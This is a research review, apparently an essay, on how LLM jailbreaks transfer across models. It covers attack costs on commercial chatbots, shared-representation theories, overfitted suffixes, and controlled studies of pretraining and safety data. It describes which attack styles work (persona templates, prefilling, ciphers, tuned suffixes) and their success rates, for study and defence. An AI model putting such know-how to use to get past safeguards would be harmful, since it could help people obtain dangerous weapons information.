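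Three automated scorers had to agree before an answer counted as harmful. On 600 answers that people had also labeled, the scorers wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe answers and missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. Missed jailbreaks are unlikely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT, because people who reviewed 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 confirmed no successful jailbreaks.

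The scorers' misses matter more in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models but the scorers missed a third of the successful jailbreaks in the check. If they had missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that always worked would have scored about 67%, below the 75% bar. The miss rate must have varied between attacks, because the expert combinations had produced ten universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. Still, finding none on Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence of resistance than the zeros for Claude and GPT.

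### What the cost estimates measure

The $58 and $278 figures are average costs per jailbreak found, counting jailbreaks that are universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack as working in every domain tested, but the technical report doesn't support that, because Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology.

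Timm and colleagues made a second estimate for an attacker who wants just one jailbreak in a chosen domain. This attacker tries each combination on a few requests, tests the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first that proves reliable. The cost is roughly

price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works

with a correction for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick give an attacker fewer chances than ten different tricks. Outside biology, the estimates run from $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

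If no combination works, the last factor has no upper limit, so the researchers calculate a minimum cost. A pool that should contain three successes on average has about a 5% chance of containing none, so they assume the true average is at most three. This gives a cost of at least $14,200. The minimum depends on how many combinations they tested as well as on the model's strength. It is the same for biology on Grok 4.5 as for every domain on Claude Fable 5.

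The "hundredfold" gap that FAR.AI reports therefore comes from comparing an estimate with a lower bound. Dividing $14,200 by $58 gives about 245. When both costs come from the second method, the two strongest models cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini, though the real ratios could be far larger. The test measured no gap in biology.

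All of these figures are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and chooses among fixed combinations. The team left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the team deliberately did not make the test as hard as possible.

### Which building blocks worked on several models

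Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of combinations with and without each block. Three blocks consistently raised success across Grok, Gemini and the five domains. Three others helped more with some models and domains than with others. FAR.AI redacted some details of the successful jailbreaks from its public report, which makes it hard to match these blocks to the causes that *Jailbroken* proposed.

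Of the 500 expert combinations, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least 116 must have been universal on both, though perhaps in different domains. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, the expected number would be about 178. A count well above that would suggest that the two models tend to fail on the same combinations, but these totals don't show whether the actual count was that high.

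The researchers also compared random and expert combinations on Grok and Gemini. For each set, they ranked the ten model-domain pairs by average success rate. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. They concluded that expertise strengthens attacks on weak points that random search already finds.

This is a reasonable claim about where the weak points are, but it does not show that they have a common cause. Both sets used the same 67 blocks and were divided about equally among the same 23 ways of presenting a request, so they would probably reveal the same weak domains whatever made those domains weak. The correlation also compares two search methods, not two models, so Grok and Gemini could each have a stable pattern of weaknesses and still fail for different reasons.

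### Different causes or different investment

When the same 1,500 attacks were tried on four products, Anthropic's and OpenAI's were at least tens of times harder to break than Grok and Gemini. One explanation is that the models have different weaknesses, and the public techniques happen to work better on Grok and Gemini. Another is that all four would have similar weaknesses without added defenses, but Anthropic and OpenAI have done more to defend theirs.

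The best evidence for the second explanation comes from comparisons within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads work on jailbreaks at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that in one model his team tested, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours to find, while one for other harmful requests took about ten minutes. General capability can't explain the difference, because the model is the same. Davies attributes it to work that companies direct at a narrow set of dangerous requests, such as separate classifiers and extra training. Grok fits this pattern too. Its universal biological jailbreaks disappeared between versions 4.3 and 4.5, while the other four domains had about as many universal jailbreaks as before, or more.

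Smarter models do not appear to be much safer. Davies reported that, in data from a public attack contest, scores on a benchmark of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic deployed its classifiers in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed its layered safeguards that July. The link between these defences and the results is an inference from the companies' histories, since nobody has given Grok the same defences and repeated the test.

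FAR.AI built its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on the same view. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered jailbreak of these types reliably gets it to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, though passing does not certify the model as secure. FAR.AI treats failure as a sign of missing engineering because competitors already use defences that stop these jailbreaks.

If investment explains the gap, we can infer little from it about underlying causes. FAR.AI attacked finished products through their public interfaces, so a result of zero may mean that the model refused or that a filter blocked the exchange. Without its filters, Claude Fable 5 might or might not be vulnerable to the same three building blocks as Grok and Gemini. Finding out would require running the same attacks on the models without their filters, which only the developers can do.

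Some results from less protected models suggest that models share weaknesses. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported that the model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests, but on up to 99.4% when the researchers prefilled its answer with the same short text each time. The weakness to prefilling seen in Llama-2-7B-Chat therefore also appears in a much newer model from another developer. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. That weakness could be particular to DeepSeek, carried over because nobody fixed it.

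### The UK institute's record against newer results

Davies also said that his team had jailbroken every model it had tested. He mentions the team's work on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so his claim predates Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Even then, jailbreaking had become much harder. A known public attack broke one model in about ten minutes, while another model released six months later took more than seven hours. Breaking the latest models at the time took from about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the company.

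FAR.AI's zero success rates from July 2026 are consistent with this record, because FAR.AI used fixed attacks while the institute's testers look for new ones. Seven hours of work would cost $14,000, the floor implied by random search, only at a rate of $2,000 an hour. If a skilled tester could break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in similar time, the cost would be well below that floor.

Other tests from 2026 had similar results. That spring, covert testers from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, obtained feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, each in less than 12 hours (Bot Mutiny, *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans*, 2026). Two plans involved explosives and two involved the electrical grid. In July, researchers at the technology company Cisco got information about biological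 weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. None of the models resisted completely, and success rates reached 88% (Constantin, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, 2026).

These testers needed only one plan or one useful answer, not a universal jailbreak, whereas FAR.AI required a single attack to work on three quarters of a domain. Anthropic drew the same distinction when the US government restricted access to two of its models in June 2026. According to the security company F5 (2026), Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that every deployed model has weaknesses of that kind. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and the models returned with an additional classifier.

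The newest figures suggest that large differences between models persist. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows that in a public contest in November 2026, the chance of a single attempt breaking a model's safeguards ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 38-fold difference across 24 models. In Gray Swan's own tests, 5.7% of chemical and 6.2% of biological attempts succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 1.4% and 2.9% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates are not comparable with FAR.AI's costs. Even at 1.4% per attempt, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

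## Similar internal representations as an explanation of transfer

Transfer seems to depend on how similar two models are. Image attacks transferred only between closely related models, and suffixes tuned on Vicuna worked well on GPT-3.5, perhaps because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Angell, Brinkmann and He made this idea testable by proposing that if a jailbreak works on one model, it should also work on models that represent text similarly. In the conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), they conclude that transfer comes from shared representations rather than incidental flaws.

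### Testing 33 attacks on 20 models

The team applied 33 ready-made attacks to each of 313 harmful requests from a public test collection, producing just over 10,000 prompts. They sent every prompt ten times to each of 20 open models: seven from Meta's Llama family, seven from Google's Gemma family and six from Alibaba's Qwen family. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. A language model then scored each of the roughly two million answers from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave.

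For nearly one prompt in five, the scores of the ten answers ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. With only one answer per prompt, chance would have decided whether many of these prompts counted as jailbreaks.

The researchers selected the prompts whose average score, or strength, passed a chosen threshold on the source, the model where the attack starts. The transfer rate is the share of those prompts whose highest score on the target counts as a success. This standard is lenient for the target, because a prompt that gets harmful help 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of getting it at least once in ten independent tries. Two models can therefore share a jailbreak by this measure even if it nearly always works on one and the other usually refuses.

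### Measuring similarity by nearest neighbours

Researchers can't compare two models' activations number by number, because the vectors often have different lengths and models that behave identically can still use different internal coordinates. Angell and colleagues instead compared the relations between prompts. They gave every model the same set of about 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the activation at the last token of each, in a layer partway through the model. They then linked each instruction to the 100 others with the closest activations, producing a graph for each model of which prompts it represents as alike.

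The similarity of two models is the number of links that appear in both graphs, divided by the number that appear in at least one. Suppose two graphs have 10 links each and share 6. Together they contain 14 different links, so their similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. Identical graphs score 1. If each prompt has 100 neighbours out of 10,000 prompts, two unrelated graphs would share about 1% of their links by chance and score about 0.005.

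Rotating all of a model's activations doesn't change any of the links, so the measure isn't affected by differences in coordinates. Two models can therefore score as highly similar even if a refusal direction found in one has to be rotated before it works in the other.

The method comes from research on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data and even the type of input. If that is right, and jailbreaks exploit the shared representation, progress in AI would tend to make separately built models vulnerable to the same attacks. The usual score in that research is the share of each item's neighbours that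 two models have in common. It would be 0.6 in the example above, so its values are not directly comparable with those of Angell and colleagues.

Critics have since narrowed the hypothesis. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) argues that people usually invoke it in a much broader form than the original experiments supported. It also shows that the neighbour score depends on the size of the neighbourhood. If every item counts as a neighbour of every other, any two models score a perfect 1. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise similarity scores. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for randomly matched items, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were close neighbours, but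 not on how far apart those neighbours were.

Angell and colleagues used the kind of measure that held up after this correction. But the weaker form of the hypothesis still gives less reason to expect shared jailbreaks, because two models might both place a disguised request near ordinary fiction-writing prompts when only one places it close enough to treat it as fiction.

### What similarity predicts

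Pairs of models with more similar representations tended to share more jailbreaks, though in a talk Angell (2026) called the correlation loose. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models. Similar representations may therefore be enough for two models to share many jailbreaks, but they aren't necessary.

Dissimilar models might share jailbreaks simply because the target is vulnerable to most attacks, including most of those that work on the source. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the work by Gupta and colleagues, proposes another explanation, that text attacks can transfer without close agreement between models' internals because every model receives text as the same kind of discrete tokens. Images enter through a component that each developer trains separately, so an attack hidden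 in the pixels acts more like an edit to one model's internals. This would explain why image jailbreaks transferred so poorly.

Family membership may explain part of the correlation. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and in 57 of them both models belong to the same family. These pairs had higher similarity, as expected, because models in a family often share training data or learn from one another's answers. They probably share some refusal data as well. Any of these overlaps could produce both similar activations and similar weaknesses, and Angell accepted that similarity might be a proxy for something else. The 133 pairs from different families are therefore a better test of whether similarity itself explains transfer.

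The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which fits the Platonic hypothesis. But only six of the 20 models are that large, so this result is based on just 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

An audience member at Angell's talk offered one model before and after refusal training as a counterexample. The two versions would represent harmless prompts almost identically, yet only one would refuse harmful requests. Angell conceded that such cases could be constructed, but replied that harmless prompts are a harder test, so a correlation found with them is more impressive. This is a fair defence of the correlation, but it doesn't support the claim that safety training is irrelevant, because refusal training would barely affect the measure.

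Other measures of similarity also predict shared weaknesses. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compares what models write instead of their activations. In its experiments, tuning defensive prompts for a few representative models gave most of the benefit of tuning a separate prompt for each model. This suggests that models fall into groups with similar weaknesses, but it does not show whether internal representations cause the grouping, because models with similar training tend to resemble each other in both behaviour and activations.

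*One Leak Away* (2025) uses probes on the activations that jailbreak prompts produce in an original model to predict whether each jailbreak will also work on fine-tuned versions of that model (versions trained further for a particular use). For descendants of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the predictions were right about 75% of the time or more from roughly the fifteenth layer onward, even for a descendant left out of the probes' training. The activations therefore contain information about transfer. But Llama-2-7B-Chat had already been through refusal training, so its activations reflect that training as well as whatever the model learned before it.

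### Making one model more like another

A correlation between similarity and transfer could have many causes, so Angell and colleagues tried to change similarity directly. They used distillation, in which a student model learns from answers written by a teacher model. They chose three pairs in which the student and teacher came from different model families, and trained each student only on its teacher's answers to harmless instructions.

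Similarity rose quickly in all three pairs and then levelled off. The largest gain came from distilling Gemma 2 27B into Qwen 2.5 14B, which raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. If the two graphs are the same size, the share of links they have in common rose from about 44% to 59%. The other two pairs gained between 0.10 and 0.12. These gains are large, given that similarity between any two of the original models rarely exceeded 0.5.

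Transfer from student to teacher also rose, both for the ready-made attacks and for suffixes that the researchers tuned on the student. The gain was marginal for the smallest student. Angell said that with larger models, the tuned suffixes transferred almost 50% more often than before distillation, and in some cases the increase was greater.

The result for ready-made attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. Distillation changes only the student, so a fixed set of prompts works exactly as well on the teacher as before, and only the set of prompts that count as strong on the student can change. Transfer would rise if the student became vulnerable to the attacks that work on the teacher, but also if attacks that already failed on the teacher stopped working on the student.

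Angell described such a case. A well-known persona template scored almost 0.9 on average on Qwen 2.5 7B but did poorly on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it became much more resistant to the template. Removing such prompts from the list of strong jailbreaks raises the transfer rate even if the teacher doesn't fail on any new prompts. The suffix experiment is better evidence, because new suffixes made for the distilled student broke the teacher more often.

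Even there, distillation may have copied more than representations. A student can also pick up the teacher's tone, usual opening words and readiness to follow odd instructions, any of which could affect which jailbreaks work. The training data also had to include refusals written by the student, because training on harmless answers alone destroys much of a model's tendency to refuse. Distillation therefore partly rebuilt the student's safety training while changing its representations.

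Angell compared the jailbreak experiment to *Subliminal Learning*, in which a student model learned to prefer owls from number sequences written by a teacher with that preference. The effect appeared only when the student and teacher had the same base model. None of the three pairs in the jailbreak experiment shared a base model, so the students probably learned from the visible content of the teachers' answers.

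A useful control would be to train the same student on harmless answers from a different model, then test transfer to the original teacher. If transfer rose just as much, resemblance to the teacher would not explain the increase. A questioner similarly suggested that extra training of any kind might have made Qwen safer, and Angell said the evidence could not distinguish the explanations. An early abstract included the claim that greater similarity "causally" increases transfer. The conference version replaced "causally" with "systematically", which fits the evidence better.

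### Why personas travel further than ciphers

Persona attacks transferred far more often than ciphers, which encode or scramble a request. Angell used "persona" broadly, to include prompts in which another language model rewrites the request as a hypothetical or adds an appeal to authority. In the conference paper, the team suggests that attacks in natural language exploit representations common to many models, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models.

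If so, there are at least two kinds of failure. Every large model has learned from human writing how stories, experts and teachers sound, so a prompt that gets one model to treat a harmful request as acceptable has a good chance of working on others. Cipher attacks depend on what a model can decode and what its refusal training covered, which vary more between models. Angell also suspected that jailbreaks have several mechanisms, and that this might be why nobody has found a single underlying one. On this view, persona attacks work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness, which is similar to the competing objectives proposed in *Jailbroken*.

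Differences in how well the models read altered requests could also produce this contrast, just as poor reading ability made Base64 attacks fail on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 20 models differ 140-fold in size. In an example from the talk, a model that received a request with the vowels removed gave a harmless general answer about logging in to another computer.

Persona attacks also vary in how well they transfer between models. The template that Qwen learned to resist worked extremely well on between three and six of the 20 models, including the Gemma 2 models, but was weak against the rest. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 resisted a persona attack that worked on GPT-4. Despite the high average for persona attacks, at least one therefore exploits a weakness that only a few models have.

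### Attacks fitted to a single model

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues examine why many jailbreaks fail to transfer. They argue that a search algorithm fits an attack so closely to the source model's parameters that the attack stops working when those parameters change.

To see how an attack works, Lin and colleagues removed parts of a prompt and measured how much each removal changed the model's prediction of what the prompt was for. In one plainly worded request, the two words that revealed the harm accounted for 58% of the total effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they added a suffix tuned on that model, the suffix accounted for 63% and the two words for 15%. On the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, the same suffix accounted for 35%, and the model refused. They conclude that the suffix drew the 7B model's focus away from the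 harmful words, but that the 13B model's focus returned to them.

The paper's figures only partly support this explanation. On the target model, the combined share of the two revealing words rose to 26%, but each word's share was about the same as that of ordinary words such as "how" and "to". The model refused even though the harmful words didn't stand out. The suffix had clearly lost influence, but the explanation for the refusal is less certain, and the detailed figures come from a single request.

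A second test swapped the two halves of the suffix. The suffix's share on the source model fell from 63% to 40%, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The drop shows that order matters, but it matters in ordinary prose too, since a scenario written in plain language also lost influence when they swapped its beginning and end.

The transfer rates are better evidence. Lin and colleagues tuned suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested them on other models with 520 harmful requests. They did the same with an attack in which another language model rewrites the request in plain language. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained no stock refusal phrase.

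| Target | Tuned suffix | Rewritten request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1.4 | 56.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.7 | 67.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.3 | 79.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.1 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4 | 27.2 | 85.6 |
| o1-preview | 43.3 | 72.1 |

Rewritten requests succeeded at fairly similar rates across target models, as we would expect if attacks in plain language depend less on the details of one model. The suffixes' success rates varied far more across targets, from 1.4% to 96.1%. However, checking for refusal phrases overstates how well the rewritten requests worked. The answers they obtained from these models averaged only about 1.5 to 2.4 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, so many of the "successes" contained little harmful help.

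Lin and colleagues also built an attack meant to avoid close fitting, and it transferred better than the other two. Its success rate on GPT-4 was 97.7% by the phrase check and 63.6% when a language model also had to judge the answer harmful.

Overfitting and similarity are compatible explanations. An attack fitted to one model should still work on another to the extent that the two are alike, as happened when distillation made tuned suffixes transfer better. The disagreement is over whether jailbreaks that are stronger on the source model transfer more often. Angell and colleagues found that they do, but most of their evidence comes from ready-made attacks, whose strength on one model is a fair sign that they work in general. An attack tuned by a search algorithm may instead be strong because it exploits peculiarities of the source model, and Zou and colleagues had already found that tuning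 a suffix for too long reduced transfer.

### Whether the fault lies in representations or in safety training

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in the representations that models compute, and not merely because safety training fails to generalise. Their experiments can't separate these two explanations, because all 20 models had received safety training and the team never varied that training by itself.

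Comparing two of the models that Lin and colleagues targeted comes closer to such a test. Llama-2-13B-Chat and this version of Vicuna-13B both started from the same pretrained Llama 2 model, but Meta trained its own version much more heavily to refuse. The same suffixes succeeded on 1.4% of requests to Llama-2-13B-Chat and 92.3% of requests to Vicuna-13B, with harmfulness scores of 1.05 and 3.23. Because the models share an origin, a difference that large must come mainly from their later training.

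The low figure for Llama-2-13B-Chat also counts against the idea that similar models always share jailbreaks. Meta built it in much the same way as the 7B model on which Lin and colleagues tuned the suffixes, and Meade and colleagues had also found that attacks transferred poorly between the two. Angell found that transfer between similar models was never weak, but he averaged over many ready-made attacks, so a single family of attacks tuned to a particular model can be an exception.

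The results make more sense together if similar representations make two models tend to fall for the same jailbreaks, while safety training largely determines how many jailbreaks work on each. Qwen's new resistance to the persona template fits this explanation, since a student model that comes to resemble its teacher can inherit its strengths as well as its weaknesses.

It is unclear how far the pattern extends beyond Llama, Gemma and Qwen. All 20 models are text-only, use the same general architecture and have at most 70 billion parameters, and their developers trained them on much of the same public text. The models may have similar representations because capable models inevitably converge, as the Platonic hypothesis holds, or because these three companies used similar data and methods. If the second explanation is right, a developer who used different data and methods could build a model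 that shares fewer of the others' weaknesses.

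## How far models fail on the same prompts

Angell and colleagues' 20 models differed in size, pretraining data and safety training at once, so we can't tell from their results which of these makes two models fail on the same prompts. Chang and colleagues instead built 150 small models that differ in controlled ways.

### Twins and same-recipe pairs

Chang and colleagues began with DataDecide, a public collection that includes models with one billion parameters. It covers 25 data recipes, each a particular choice of text and rules for filtering and mixing it. For each recipe, DataDecide offers three base models pretrained with different random seeds. The researchers gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples.

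All 150 models received the same safety training. Twins come from the same base model and differ only in the order of their safety examples. Same-recipe pairs come from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and cross-recipe pairs come from separate runs on different data.

Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge model labeled every answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. The researchers calculated each model's non-refusal rate on each prompt, then compared pairs of models by correlating their rates across the prompts.

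To correct these correlations for noise, Chang and colleagues estimated each model's reliability by splitting its answers into odd- and even-numbered ones and correlating the two halves. If the halves correlate at r, the reliability of the full set is 2r/(1+r). Reliability was about 0.94 to 0.95 for 12 models built on one recipe. Twins among these models had a raw correlation of 0.930 and a corrected correlation of 0.984.

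To check this method, the researchers repeated the safety training of those 12 models with the same seeds, which produced models with slightly different weights. The corrected correlation between originals and repeats averaged 0.9999, so a figure well below 1 points to a stable difference between two models.

| Pair | What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Twins | Pretraining run, pretraining data, safety training | 0.984 |
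| Same-recipe | Pretraining data, safety training | 0.811 |
| Cross-recipe | Safety training | 0.779 |

The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.173, more than five times as much as sharing a data recipe (0.032).

The models' weaknesses are more similar than different, although the study's title stresses the differences. If each model's pattern of weaknesses is the sum of a part common to all the models and a part of its own, the correlation between two models' patterns is the common part's share of the variance. Under this assumption, about 78% of the stable variation is common to all 150 models, 3% comes from the data recipe, 17% from the pretraining run and less than 2% from the order of the safety examples.

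The 3% figure may understate how much data matters, because many of the recipes draw on the same sources. The most unusual recipe kept only the documents that a quality classifier rated in the top 3%. Models trained on it had an average correlation of 0.647 with models from other recipes.

The 17% does not come from the seed itself. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more with its original seed, so the starting values and the order of the data were identical. Tiny differences in the processors' arithmetic still made the weights diverge from the first step. After safety training, models from the three runs correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for pairs of models trained with that same recipe. A developer who repeated a pretraining run exactly would therefore get a model with largely new quirks.

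### Templates and single prompts

For the 1,212 prompts that combine a request with a jailbreak template, the researchers could also isolate the effects of particular pairings, such as a weak template that happens to work well with one request.

| Corrected correlation | Twins | Same-recipe | Cross-recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of the 91 templates | 0.980 | 0.741 | 0.713 |
| Whole prompts | 0.982 | 0.772 | 0.741 |
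| Pairing effects only | 0.946 | 0.421 | 0.365 |

Models agreed on pairings of template and request at 0.365 even when their pretraining data differed. They therefore failed on the same prompts more often than template strength and request difficulty would explain. A shared cause would produce such overlap, but here the overlap could come from the models' common safety training. Twins agreed far more closely than same-recipe pairs, so more than half of the pairing pattern was specific to the pretraining run.

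These differences matter when testing a single model. The most effective template on one model was also the most effective on its twin 67% of the time, but on a same-recipe partner only 27%. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on a same-recipe partner in about a quarter of cases.

Most differences were of degree, however. Of the prompts that got past refusal at least 90% of the time on one model, 58.7% also did so on a cross-recipe partner. About 22% of prompts were that effective on a typical model, so this is nearly three times the rate expected by chance. Prompts that worked at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% on the other made up 0.4% of the total. An attacker who finds a strong prompt on one of these models can usually expect it to work less reliably on another, but seldom to fail completely.

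The judge overcounted successful attacks. It labeled 52.8% of answers as non-refusals, but a check against human labels put the true figure at about 27.8%. The gap between twins and same-recipe pairs remained with a second judge. With human labels for four of the models, the gap was 0.156, though the 95% interval is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294. The study also provides little direct evidence about large commercial models, since its largest models have one billion parameters. The gap was somewhat wider at 150 million and 300 million parameters, but three sizes this small are a poor basis for predicting the gap in much larger models.

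### Changing the safety data

All 150 models learned to refuse from the same examples, which could explain much of their similarity. To test this, Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public collections and retrained three of the base models. With the new data, twins correlated at 0.966 and same-recipe pairs at 0.788, and the gap between them was almost unchanged.

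The correlation was much lower when the two models in a pair had learned from different safety data. It was 0.558 for models built from the same base model and 0.470 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same recipe. Changing the safety data therefore had a larger effect on which prompts worked than changing the pretraining run did, so Chang and colleagues limit their conclusion about pretraining runs to models with the same safety training.

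Almost all of the drop came from 2,000 prompts in a collection called WildJailbreak, on which models from the same base model correlated at 0.390 across the two safety sets. On the template prompts, they still correlated at 0.821. The original safety data included 49,965 examples from WildJailbreak's training set and the replacement had none, so the two groups of models differed most on a style of attack that only one group had been trained against.

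Mismatched generalisation would predict this result. The result also suggests that 0.779 is too high an estimate for models from different companies, which generally use different safety data.

### Seven models and 6,000 prompts

A test of models from different developers seemed at first to show much less overlap. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to three Gemma, two Llama and two Qwen models. The prompts included harmful requests, attempts to override a system's instructions, and ordinary questions. A language model judged that 1,535 of the 41,944 answers (3.66%) complied with a malicious intent.

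Of the 509 prompts on which at least one of the seven models failed, all seven failed on only 18 (3.5%). The three Gemma models, and no others, all failed on another 43. Because so few prompts made every model fail, Mishra and colleagues conclude that harmful answers are often specific to one model.

But 18 is enormous compared with chance. If every model failed on a random 3.66% of prompts, independently of the others, the expected number of prompts that break all seven would be

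6,000 × 0.0366⁷ ≈ 0.0000005

Using each model's own failure rate (1.5% to 6.2%) gives an even smaller number. The table compares the observed counts with two calculations that use these rates.

| Prompts that broke | Observed | Expected if all prompts were equally difficult | Expected if only about 516 prompts could break any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one model | 509 | 1,370 | 509 |
| Exactly one model | 159 | 1,230 | 48 |
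| All three Gemmas and no others | 43 | 1 | 41 |
| All seven models | 18 | 0.0000002 | 0.5 |

A prompt that caused at least one model to fail caused three to fail on average. If all prompts were equally difficult, the failures would be spread over far more of them.

The obvious explanation is that the prompts differ in difficulty. About 47% were labeled benign, and models had little reason to give a harmful answer to a recipe or coding question. The last column therefore assumes that only about 516 prompts can make any model fail, and that each model fails on those prompts independently, at the rate needed to match its total number of failures. Under these assumptions, the expected number of prompts that all seven models fail on rises from almost nothing to 0.5.

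Mishra and colleagues attribute the 43 prompts in the Gemma result to the training data and methods that models in a family share. But the Gemma models failed on 5% to 6% of prompts, and the others on at most 3.1%. Under the same assumption, this difference alone would give about 41 prompts, so the count is weak evidence of a vulnerability particular to the Gemma family.

The last column still predicts far too few prompts that broke just one model and far too few that broke all seven. We'd expect this if the 516 prompts also differ in difficulty. For example, suppose 30 of them were so hard to refuse that each model failed on them 93% of the time. If the models failed independently, 30 × 0.93⁷ ≈ 18 of those prompts would break all seven.

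Unequal difficulty could therefore explain the 18 shared failures even if the models had nothing in common but the prompts. Some of these prompts may be borderline requests that all three developers were content for their models to answer. Others may reflect the judge's mistakes, since even two people who labelled the same 1,050 answers disagreed, marking 161 and 103 as harmful. But a prompt may also be difficult for every model because it exploits a weakness they all have, and the counts can't rule that out. The test also used only one answer per prompt, so some prompts that only one model appeared to fail might make others fail on another try.

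A better baseline would use other models to estimate the expected result on each prompt. Tieman and Markou (2026) did something similar for exam-style questions in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question draws models to the same wrong answer. Pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than expected, by about 14% of the largest possible excess. But their baseline uses each model's overall error rate to estimate how often both are wrong, so questions that are hard for every model may account for part of this excess. With the seven-model data, researchers could estimate each prompt's difficulty for a pair of models from the results of the other five.

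### A map of failure regions

Models might fail on the same style of prompt even if they don't fail on the same prompts. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) looked for such styles by sorting prompts into a grid of 625 cells. One axis measures how indirectly a prompt makes its request, and the other how much authority its writer claims. For each model, a search program repeatedly rewrote prompts and kept the one in each cell that produced the most harmful answer.

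They compared five models: Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. The overlap score for a pair is the number of cells that appear in both models' maps divided by the number that appear in at least one. Scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. Llama and Mistral, which come from different companies, had the highest score, while the three pairs of Anthropic models scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Sharing a developer did not noticeably increase the overlap.

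The counts behind this comparison don't add up. The appendix lists 64 cells in which one model failed, 43 in which two did, 28 for three, 30 for four and 28 for all five. That makes 193 cells with at least one failure, but the appendix also lists 296 with none, which would leave 329.

The overlap scores don't fit the 193 cells either. Across all ten pairs of models, those counts add up to 587 shared cells out of 1,389, or 0.42. If the scores came from these cells, 0.42 would be their weighted average, but it is lower than the smallest score, 0.48. Munshi and colleagues must have calculated the scores from a different set of cells. The most likely set is every cell for which the search had found a prompt, including those where the answer was not harmful enough to count as a failure. If so, the published scores partly measure which cells the search reached.

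If the list of 193 cells is correct, 0.42 is a better estimate of how much the failures overlap. Scattering the same number of failures at random over the grid would give about 0.09. That comparison exaggerates the evidence for a shared weakness, because the search may have reached the same parts of the grid on every model. Each model also has its own prompt in each cell, and the overlap comparison did not involve trying one model's prompts on another. Two models that fail in the same cell may therefore be vulnerable to the same style of request even if no single jailbreak works on both.

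### Why averages look more alike than single prompts

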